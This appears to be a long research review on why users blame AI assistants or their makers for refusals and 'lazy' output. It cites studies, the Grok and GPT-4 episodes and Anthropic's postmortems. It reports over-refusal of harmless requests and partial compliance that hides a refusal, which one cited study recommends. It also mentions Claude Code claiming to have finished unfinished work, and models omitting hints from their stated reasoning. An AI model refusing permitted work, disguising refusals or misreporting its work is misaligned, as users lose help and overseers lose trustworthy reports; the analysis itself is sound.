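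None of these studies was specifically about refusals. In the closest, *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), Banks interviewed 28 people and showed them seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. A complaint Banks calls "non-performance" came up in nearly all of them. It covers poor answers, avoiding the job and doing something other than what the user asked. In one conversation, a person who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost, and the AI suggests that other people may find them exhausting. Participants objected to the cruelty, but they also mentioned 12 times that the AI had not done what the person asked.

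Some of Banks's participants blamed the programmer, including people who did not use such systems. "It's a problem with the programmer," one said of an AI that seemed to be looking after its own interests. More knowledgeable participants often blamed the user for a poor prompt. Participants blamed the user and the programmer least when the AI urged a student to write a chaotic, illogical paper. Of the 28 participants, 25 called this bad behaviour, and several thought that the AI must be broken or hacked. Experienced participants in the study by Rapp and colleagues also suspected a fault in the machine when it produced nonsense.

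Banks's participants were judging a stranger's prompt. Psychologists have observed that people tend to take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, so knowledgeable users may be less ready to blame a prompt they wrote themselves. Banks notes that a single analyst interpreted the interviews and that conservatives were under-represented.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's blame averaged 78 and the user's 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's blame averaged 87 and the AI's 47. In another version, the AI gave the order and a human carried it out, and participants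 still blamed the human more.

Carro and Lagnado relate these results to Mark Alicke's "culpable control" model, in which people blame someone according to how much control that person had over a harmful outcome. They consider whether the person acted freely, how directly the action caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw it. An AI that carries out an order seems less free than a human who does the same.

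When the story included a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results, participants blamed the user less, especially when the user had asked only for money, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They scored each party separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less. Similarly, a user whose ordinary request fails may stop blaming her own wording when she starts to think about the company's part in it, but remain just as annoyed with the model. However, these stories were about a crime, and participants read exactly what each party had done, which users of real assistants seldom know.

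### When an intentional explanation is right

Many researchers think it is a mistake to read intentions into a chatbot. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that most people deal with language models on the false assumption that the models have mental states like a person's. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) states that the confusion lies with the person who receives the message. It says that treating a thermostat as if it wanted the room warmer is a harmless shortcut, but that a language model's replies are sophisticated enough to sustain the pretence long after it stops being useful.

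Experts also tend to attribute beliefs and goals to models without enough evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" for this, and gives the example of a paper reporting that models "often know" when researchers are evaluating them. The researchers had shown the models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, and the models answered correctly more often than they would have by chance.

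But the intentional stance is a way of making predictions, so we can judge it by how accurate they are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the stance as often helpful for language models, but harder to apply to them than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Some everyday uses of the stance still work. A user who says that the assistant "wants to be careful" about medical questions will probably predict its next reply about a drug dosage quite well.

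When an assistant's memory features are switched off, a user's rudeness in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Lin explains that a deployed model's weights are fixed, so it does not go on learning from its conversations, although some products store information about users separately. Within a single conversation, an insult stays in the text the model is working from and may affect later replies in a way that looks like resentment. Users who suspect a grudge can easily test the idea by starting a new chat with memory off and seeing whether the assistant is still unhelpful.

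It can be literally true that a company intended something because, unlike a model, it has employees who write rules and decide what to train for. Zhan and colleagues use this difference in their account of "banal deception", a term they take from Simone Natale. A chatbot can mislead people without any motive of its own because its designers can arrange the setting to exploit human biases. Similarly, a refusal can serve a purpose that the model does not have.

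Lin's list of six misconceptions helps to show how people get this wrong in both directions. The misconceptions are that language models:

1. are just autocomplete;
2. produce the average of the internet;
3. merely memorise their training data;
4. remember everything about a user, or nothing;
5. have a removable safety filter on top of a neutral core;
6. think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

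The sixth concerns the intentions users attribute to the model. Lin distinguishes competence at a task from agency and warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. The fluency of a refusal is therefore not evidence that the model wanted to refuse.

Training that teaches a model what to avoid changes the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills, so "the model refused" and "the company made it refuse" can both describe the same event. Users who argue over which is correct may not actually disagree. People who wrongly believe that a language model can only produce bland averages will see a cautious, colourless reply as unavoidable and blame the company too little. Lin attributes the "assistant voice" partly to default settings and to long, cautious system prompts, which companies choose.

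A company is responsible for its assistant's refusals, but it may not have intended them. Suppose an assistant refuses to help a novelist with a murder scene. If the company has a rule against such scenes, it intended the refusal. It may instead have set a strict filter against violent content and accepted that the filter would block some novelists. Or training may have produced the habit without anyone noticing.

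People do not always distinguish side effects from goals. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. If users judge AI companies in the same way, they will tend to call over-refusals intentional even when the company only tolerated them as a side effect.

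Some explanations that attribute motives to the assistant are easier to check if users restate them as claims about the company. The woman with the wartime diary might say that the assistant "doesn't like" descriptions of killing. If she says instead that the company tells its model to avoid them, she can compare that claim with the company's published rules.

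## What the assistant's own words lead users to believe

Users reason from the wording of the reply, since few are likely to look up a company's published rules. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *'I cannot complete this request' is getting ridiculous*, one person found it "pretty obvious" that OpenAI was running another layer of moderation, because stock phrases that did not fit the conversation kept appearing. Advice in the thread included telling the assistant to write "Certainly!" wherever it would have written "I'm sorry".

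The person may have been right about the moderation layer. But a model can also learn stock phrases in training, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence of which layer produced it. The wording does affect how people feel about the refusal and whom they suspect.

### How users rate refusals

When an assistant refuses without giving a reason, the user has to guess one. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial: a brief baseline with no reason, factual, diverting and opinionated. They ran two studies, one on the model's technical limits and one on policies that restrict what it may discuss. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

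Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, put numbers on such differences. They gave 480 Americans ordinary-looking requests, each with a reason for asking. A participant might request classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone looking for jokes to offend people with. Each participant rated eight replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance. Some replies answered in full, and the rest held back in one of four ways:

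- a direct refusal, with no reason;
- a refusal with a reason;
- redirection, which declines but offers something related;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never mentions that anything is missing.

The table compares each with a full answer on seven-point scales. A full answer scored about 5.4 for both helpfulness and transparency, and 2.3 for frustration.

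| Reply | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did best by a wide margin, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it, but the transparency ratings are a reason for caution. Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, even though it concealed that it was a refusal. They noticed that the answer was incomplete, but a vague reply contains no refusal to object to. Someone who later learns that the vagueness was deliberate has better grounds for distrust than someone who got an honest refusal. The experiment used single exchanges, so it can't show how people would react to that discovery.

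Participants playing someone with harmful aims found refusals, if anything, more frustrating than other participants did, but Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in their roles.

Users voting on real requests also favor ordinary replies over refusals. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, visitors type a request, read replies from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained software to sort the replies in 49,938 of these contests. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary replies, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals won 4%.

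The penalty for ethical refusals was smaller in some circumstances. Longer refusals gained nine percentage points for each standard deviation of length, and refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the request gained 1.6 points on the same measure. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation software flagged the request as potentially harmful, compared with 7% when it did not. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to unflagged requests, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

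Pasch suggests that users may find ethical refusals patronising. The votes are consistent with this, but they do not record users' reasons, and the technical and ethical refusals were responses to different requests. When one model says it can't look up today's gold price, the rival model probably can't either, so its answer may not be very useful, whereas a rival may well tell a risqué joke that the first model refused to tell. Technical refusals would then lose less often even if users had no objection to moral judgment.

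In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants found an AI system's false answers more satisfying than its refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Each of the 599 American participants saw 18 questions with the system's replies. Some replies were true and some false, and for most participants a few were refusals.

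Users rated a bare statement that the system was unable to answer at 1.23 out of 5 for satisfaction when it was the response to two of the 18 questions. Adding a reason, either too little information or conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91. When the system refused four questions, a reason raised the score only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps a reason starts to sound like an excuse after people have read it several times.

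When a system occasionally said "I don't know", participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They apparently did not take the admission as a sign of care. All the refusals in this experiment were due to missing knowledge, so the result may not carry over to refusals on moral grounds.

### What motive a refusal suggests

These ratings show how much people dislike a refusal, but not why they think the assistant refused. Studies of the wording offer some clues. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed a collection of chatbot refusals and found that they open with an apology and then turn to moral judgment, with advice about what is "important" and "not appropriate". The apology implies that the chatbot has let the user down, but the advice then implies that the user should not have asked.

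*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by whether they cite inability, the system's own rules, the wrongness of the request, or no reason at all. It separately records features of the wording, such as an apology, a statement of general principle, or a reference to the model's role ("as an AI"). The scheme draws on research into how people refuse each other's requests. Someone who pleads inability takes the blame, someone who cites a rule shifts it to an outside authority, and someone who objects on moral grounds puts it on the person who asked.

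Suppose a school's IT manager wants to train staff to recognise phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords. He asks an assistant for a realistic example, and it declines.

| Reason given | Possible wording | What he may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | "I'm sorry, but as an AI I'm not able to write that kind of email." | The tool lacks the skill, and nobody meant to stop him. |
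| Rule | "My guidelines don't allow me to write phishing emails." | The company has forbidden it, perhaps to protect itself. |
| Disapproval | "Phishing hurts real people, and it would be wrong to help deceive them." | The assistant, or whoever trained it, suspects him of fraud. |

A user may not believe what the assistant's wording implies. If the assistant says it can't write an email but wrote a newsletter for him that morning, the claim will look like an excuse. A reply that cites a rule at least gives him something to check. A moral objection is the most likely to offend him, and it adds to the complaint that assistants treat adults like children. Users may react differently to these three replies even though the same training could have produced all of them.

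Evidence from inside models also suggests that users should be cautious about taking an assistant's stated reason for refusing literally. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in models with public weights. The two share a dominant "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that accompanies declining, though patterns found in safety refusals carry over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. "I can't" and "I shouldn't" may therefore come partly from the same internal process. The stated reason can still be correct, because different requests may trigger that process for different reasons.

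Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models declined 77% of the time. When they declined, they gave an ethical reason in 70% of cases, gave no reason in 23%, cited a policy in 6%, and said they were unable to help in 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and often repeated nearly the same wording. A stock phrase like those in the forum thread can therefore come from the model itself.

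The opening apology that Zappavigna describes is disappearing. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues tested, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 0 to 4%. Moral judgment has remained common. Even when a prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong. Sympathetic wording can also imply an accusation. One model declined to explain how to injure someone with a knife, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking about harming others.

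Companies write rules about harmful requests, but their models rarely mention these rules when refusing. A user who takes the wording at face value will think that the assistant disapproves, and may overlook the policy behind the refusal. However, Li and colleagues did not test how users react, and they used only harmful prompts. Models may word refusals of harmless requests differently, and users have the most reason to resent those refusals.

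### Why an assistant cannot simply explain itself

A user who doubts the stated reason can ask, "Why did you refuse?" The software then gives the model the conversation so far, and the model generates a suitable continuation. A plausible reason is suitable whether or not it is the true one. The model can answer without finding out what caused the refusal, and often it has no way to find out.

The seven layers described earlier differ in how much information the model could have about them. A content filter or safety router works outside the model and may leave no trace in the conversation. If the router sent the original request to a different model, the model explaining the refusal may not be the one that refused. If an upload tool passes on only ten pages of a diary, the model has no access to the rest. The conversation also doesn't record the random draws that selected one wording over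 another. Training changed the model's weights, but the model can't read them the way it reads a document.

The system prompt is an exception, because the model receives it as text and can quote it. An answer that reproduces a specific instruction is therefore better evidence than a vague reference to "my guidelines". It still isn't proof, because models can invent instructions and companies may tell them to keep the real ones confidential.

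The reasons a model gives for refusing probably come largely from its training text, which may include company policies, news reports and users' complaints about earlier chatbots. A user who asks whether the company ordered the refusal may get a theory that other users made up. Her phrasing can also push the answer towards what she already suspects.

In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there, and users asked Grok why. Gizmodo (2025) collected three incompatible answers. In one, the cause was "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed. In another, the suspension followed Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In the third, no suspension had taken place. Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the second answer, but AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion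 over suspension after Gaza claims* quotes Grok making the same claim. AFP also lists explanations involving technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged.

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the matter down, so his explanation deserves some doubt. But he was very probably right about Grok, because its explanations contradicted one another and so could not all have come from knowledge of the event. If one of them was true, users had no way to tell which.

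People also misreport the causes of what they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites experiments that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes. A customer who asks a shop assistant why a refund was refused faces some of the same uncertainty as a chatbot user. But the shop assistant can usually remember the conversation with the manager, while a chatbot may have no comparable memory.

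### How accurate models' self-reports are

Researchers use "introspection" for a self-report that depends on the model's internal state, and "confabulation" for one that is plausible but invented. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence for introspection as mixed. When experimenters biased models towards an answer and asked for an explanation, the models generally gave other reasons and left out the bias. Models also relied on hints that experimenters had inserted into a question, but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. However, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations seemed to use information that its behaviour alone did not reveal.

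A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes doing this by "concept injection", adding the activity pattern for a concept to the model while it runs. Models could sometimes report their internal states accurately, but not consistently. According to the paper, even a correct report may involve no introspection. For example, a model may describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training. Similarly, an assistant that attributes a refusal to its safety training may be repeating a general fact about assistants that happens to apply.

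In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model was not introspecting when it described the process behind its "creative" writing. They do accept a minimal case of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. An assistant's explanation of a refusal is usually more like the description of creative writing, because the user cannot check it against a known setting.

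*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) is the study closest to the user's question. Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, including reworded versions, and then made the requests in fresh conversations. Overall, the models' predictions were right between 80% of the time (Llama 3.1 405B) and 95.7% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5). On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. The models did not always identify these hard cases, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest possible confidence for 80% of its wrong predictions.

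Over-refusals are more likely near such boundaries than among plainly harmful requests, so users may be asking for explanations where models are worst at predicting their own behaviour. Explaining a refusal is also harder than predicting one. A model can predict that it will refuse to help make a bomb on the basis that assistants generally refuse such requests, and a person could make the same prediction without any access to the model.

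Training may make models' self-reports more accurate. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a decision task that contained a hidden preference. With sustained training, models could come to report their preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them on the reports. In the models that reported faithfully, the internal processes behind the decision and the report were more alike than in the unfaithful ones. This might eventually let researchers tell a faithful report from an invented one without relying on its wording, but the evidence so far comes only from a restricted setting.

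*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes training models to explain their own behaviour, including how a hidden system prompt affects whether they refuse. One example prompt places the assistant in a children's homework programme, and another says that the user is a certified sex-education teacher. Such prompts hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal, so the training data contained very few examples of that change, and the model never learned to report it. An ordinary user may well want to know about this change when an assistant in a company's app declines a question that it would answer elsewhere.

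### Explanations quoted as confessions

A chatbot's account of itself can look like inside information. After the suspension, AFP quoted Grok as writing that "Musk and xAI are censoring me" and that they were constantly "fiddling with my settings". Someone who already suspected censorship could read this as a leak. Companies often adjust their models, so xAI may have changed Grok's settings, but a model does not automatically receive a record of who changed its settings or why.

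Three months earlier, Grok had been inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification". When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have changed the system prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. A newspaper reader could have made the same guess from Musk's public statements on the subject, but it sounds like inside knowledge when it comes from Grok.

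News organisations have made a similar mistake with apologies. In late December 2025, Grok produced a sexualised image of two young girls. When a user asked it for an apology, it wrote one expressing deep regret and stating that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that xAI itself had said nothing for days. According to the newsletter User Mag, outlets that quoted Grok as apologising included The Guardian, Newsweek and The Hill, and a Reuters headline began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images".

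Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that Grok had only generated the text it was asked for and had no sense of what had happened. Even Ars Technica, which put "apology" in quotation marks and explained where the text came from, wrote in its opening sentence that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. Readers of the other headlines could reasonably have concluded that xAI had acknowledged the failure and promised a review, although the company had not yet commented.

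## The belief that the assistant is lazy or has been weakened to save money

A programmer asks for a complete script and gets half of one, with a comment telling her to fill in the rest. Users who complain about replies like this mostly hold one of two theories. Some think the model can do the whole job but is unwilling to make the effort. Others think the company has "nerfed" it, secretly cutting quality to save computing power.

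A user who thinks the model is being lazy may promise it a tip or threaten it, while one who thinks the company is saving money is more likely to complain, cancel or switch to a competitor. The two beliefs are compatible. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes its reporter Louise Matsakis pointing out that OpenAI saves money when its chatbot does less. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. OpenAI had a reason to welcome shorter answers, but that doesn't show that it set out to produce them.

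### GPT-4 in late 2023

When OpenAI updated GPT-4 in summer 2023, some users complained that the new version was worse. By December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, more and more people were reporting bad or incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated GPT-4 Turbo, its newest version, since 11 November. It said the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" and that model behaviour can be unpredictable.

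Users and OpenAI could both have been right. GPT-4 Turbo had only come out that November, so it could have done less work than its predecessor from the start without changing afterwards. OpenAI also said that the problem might affect only some prompts, and that its staff and customers might take a long time to notice the pattern. It called training an "artisanal, multi-person effort" and said that two runs on the same data can produce models that differ in writing style and refusal behavior. A tendency to leave work out could arise by accident in the same way.

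The Decoder also mentions the hypothesis that OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo cheaper to run by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and that some ability was lost as a result. GPT-4 Turbo did solve fewer problems than its predecessor on some coding tests, but an unlucky training run could explain that equally well.

One popular theory, which users called the "winter break hypothesis", was that ChatGPT might have learned to slow down for the holidays. Language models learn from text that people wrote, people get less done in December, and ChatGPT's system prompt included the date.

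In December 2023, a developer named Rob Lynch tested whether GPT-4 Turbo gives shorter answers when it is told the month is December. He gave it the same coding task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference far larger than chance would normally produce over that many runs. His test is the basis for the widely repeated claim, which Semafor also reported, that ChatGPT's answers were 5% shorter in December.

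The difference Lynch found was still too small to explain the complaints. Cutting 212 characters from an answer removes a few lines of code, and users were missing whole functions. Lynch also used a single task and only two dates. Almost any change to a prompt can shift the average length of the answers a little, so a proper test of the holiday theory would need all twelve months and many tasks. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the comparison and found no statistically significant difference. His result is not decisive either, because random variation between answers can hide a gap of 5% unless the number of runs is large. But the complaints had begun in the summer, which the holiday theory can't explain.

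In January 2024 OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo, intended to reduce cases of "laziness" where the model didn't finish a task. By then the company had adopted the users' word for the problem and accepted that it was real, but it did not say what caused it.

A more ordinary explanation is that training teaches models to be brief. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models given requests with several parts often omitted some parts and ignored instructions about length. The same models could write long, detailed answers when asked for detail. The software always chose the most likely next piece of text, so chance did not cause these failures. The paper suggests that training penalised long or repetitive answers. Human raters may also have marked down models that padded their answers to reach a required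 length.

Requests with many parts are also difficult because each instruction is another chance to fail. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten instructions in a prompt only about 60% of the time. The paper cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o followed all ten about 15% of the time, and takes this as a sign that one failure makes others more likely. A user who gets nine of the ten things she asked for may feel that the model couldn't be bothered with the tenth. The paper suggests asking the model which items are missing and then having it supply them.

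### Tips and threats

Users who think of the model as an unwilling worker have tried many ways to motivate it. Some have promised it money, and others have told ChatGPT that they have no hands. Semafor says the no-hands trick definitely works but gives no figures. According to Search Engine Journal, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

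In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested such claims by comparing a plain question with eight variations. Two offered a tip, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and one said that the answer was very important to the user's career. The researchers put 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, all multiple choice, to five models, asking each question 25 times per variation.

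Overall, the tips and threats made no meaningful difference. Testing eight variations on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain question for science and another 40 for engineering. Five were statistically significant for science and ten for engineering. Chance alone would produce about two in each set at the usual threshold, so a few of the effects were probably real, but most were small and some were harmful. When the prompt included an email threatening to shut the model down, two Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question.

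Only one prompt helped notably. It cast the model as an expert who desperately needed money for his mother's cancer treatment and offered a billion dollars for good work. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten percentage points, but the other models did not improve similarly.

Results for individual questions varied much more, rising by as much as 36 points and falling by as much as 35. Some of this variation must be chance, because if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 runs will differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time, even with identical prompts. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Few users repeat a question often enough to notice this, which helps explain why the belief survives.

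Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes a Penn State experiment in which GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts, four percentage points more than with very polite ones. The experiment used only 50 questions, so the difference amounts to two questions.

These experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which leave a model very little work to skip. They are therefore stronger evidence against Brin's general claim than against the narrower belief that offering a tip will make a model finish a program it would otherwise leave half-written. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may respond differently.

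### Claude in August and September 2025

Outsiders could only speculate about OpenAI's costs in 2023. There is more evidence about Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because it has twice published a postmortem (an engineering account of what went wrong) after users accused it of weakening its models.

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of contradictory answers and broken code from Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was throttling the results or had quietly changed its models. The suspicion was plausible, since Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, later acknowledged "capacity and reliability problems" through much of July and August.

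Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a 9 September notice on the company's status page, reported two bugs and said that the company never intentionally degrades its models because of demand or for any other reason. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, read that denial as a direct answer to accusations of cost-cutting. The full postmortem, published on 17 September, listed three bugs.

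1. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August, according to Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary. The figure reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
2. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips corrupted some replies with odd characters or broken code. It affected the larger Opus models from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
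3. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step in which the system picks out the most likely next pieces of text. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, therefore chose worse wording than it should have for almost two weeks.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives most of these dates and notes that heavy demand did not cause any of the three bugs.

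The 0.8% figure is a share of requests, and developers send many of them. If misrouting was random, a person who sent 100 requests had a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted. Most of that person's other replies would have been normal, as one would also expect from throttling at busy times.

Anthropic's staff missed a decline that its users had noticed. In a second post, *Anthropic* (2025), Willison quotes the company's reasons. Its tests didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls kept engineers from looking at conversations that users had not reported. Detailed complaints helped the company isolate the bugs.

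The users were right that quality had fallen, but Anthropic's explanation was very different from theirs. The postmortem was specific and included code illustrating the compiler fault, which other engineers could examine, but they could not examine the routing records. A company hiding deliberate throttling could in principle publish a list of genuine bugs and leave the throttling out. But nobody produced evidence of throttling, and the bugs were enough to explain the kinds of failure that users described.

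### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second episode concerned Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Users began complaining in early March 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that many suspected Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing.

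The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. In a report posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, she wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that she accused it of ignoring instructions, doing the opposite of what people asked, and claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. She said the decline began in February.

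Laurenzo had logs to support this, covering 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model opens a file or runs a command. Claw Times, a news site relaying The Register's account, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. It also reports that a script for detecting when Claude stopped early, dodged responsibility or asked needless permission recorded no cases before 8 March and about ten a day for the rest of the month.

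This is much better evidence than a screenshot because it tracks one team's work over months. However, it covers only that team, and the team's projects may have changed in that time.

The report estimated that the model's reasoning had become 67% shallower by late February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that Anthropic had started hiding the reasoning from users at about that time, so the saved logs no longer contained it and an analysis could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. That is a fair objection to the 67% estimate, but hiding the reasoning could not have caused the fall in file reads. Cherny also named two real changes. From 9 February the newest model, Opus 4.6, set its own reasoning length, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium.

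On 23 April the company went further. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes to the product.

| Change | In force | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort as the default, in place of high | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, because on high effort the screen sometimes seemed frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper restarts after an hour's break | A bug repeated the clearing at every turn |
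| A limit on length in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy replies from the new Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later check why it made each edit. It also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires when a session is idle, and the system then has to process the conversation again. Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning at that point to reduce the processing. The software should have done this once, but because of the bug, after one long break it kept discarding all except the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and forget things.

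The discarded reasoning also meant that the cache no longer matched the conversation, which made each request more expensive to process. Anthropic thinks this mismatch is why some subscribers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Users who noticed the model forgetting things and hit their limits early in the same week had good reason to suspect rationing, although the bug was raising costs.

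The length limit was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The 3% figure applies only to the length limit, on a single test, though people have since quoted it as if it measured the whole decline. The company gave no such figure for the effort setting or the bug. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a far larger number from Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec. Kennedy told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, counting defects, security problems and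 unfinished tasks. The two figures measure different things, and neither is an estimate of how much worse Claude Code became for an average user.

Because the three changes affected different people at different times, together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff did not reproduce it at first, partly because many were using a different version of the program.

### Trade-offs and secret intent

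The complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026), although the models themselves were not the cause. Users were also partly right about intent, because Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

In the same postmortem, Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements can be true if "models" means only the weights, which the effort setting does not change. A subscriber has no reason to make that distinction, since she pays for the product and the product got worse. Twitter relied on a similarly narrow definition of shadowbanning when it denied the practice.

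But Anthropic announced the effort change in a Claude Code dialog box, and Cherny posted on X on 6 March about how to change the setting back. Still, one commenter on Hacker News learned of the new default only after his results "nosedived" and he had lost about a day's work. Even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, most users stayed on medium. Some may have preferred the speed, and others may never have realised they had a choice.

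It is harder to say whether Anthropic made the change to save money. A model that reasons less is both faster and cheaper to run, so either could have been the reason. Cherny described medium effort as a sweet spot on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve", which includes both. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a sceptic who thought "latency" was only a convenient excuse for making idle sessions cheaper. Anthropic's postmortem does mention cost when discussing idle sessions, but as a saving for the user.

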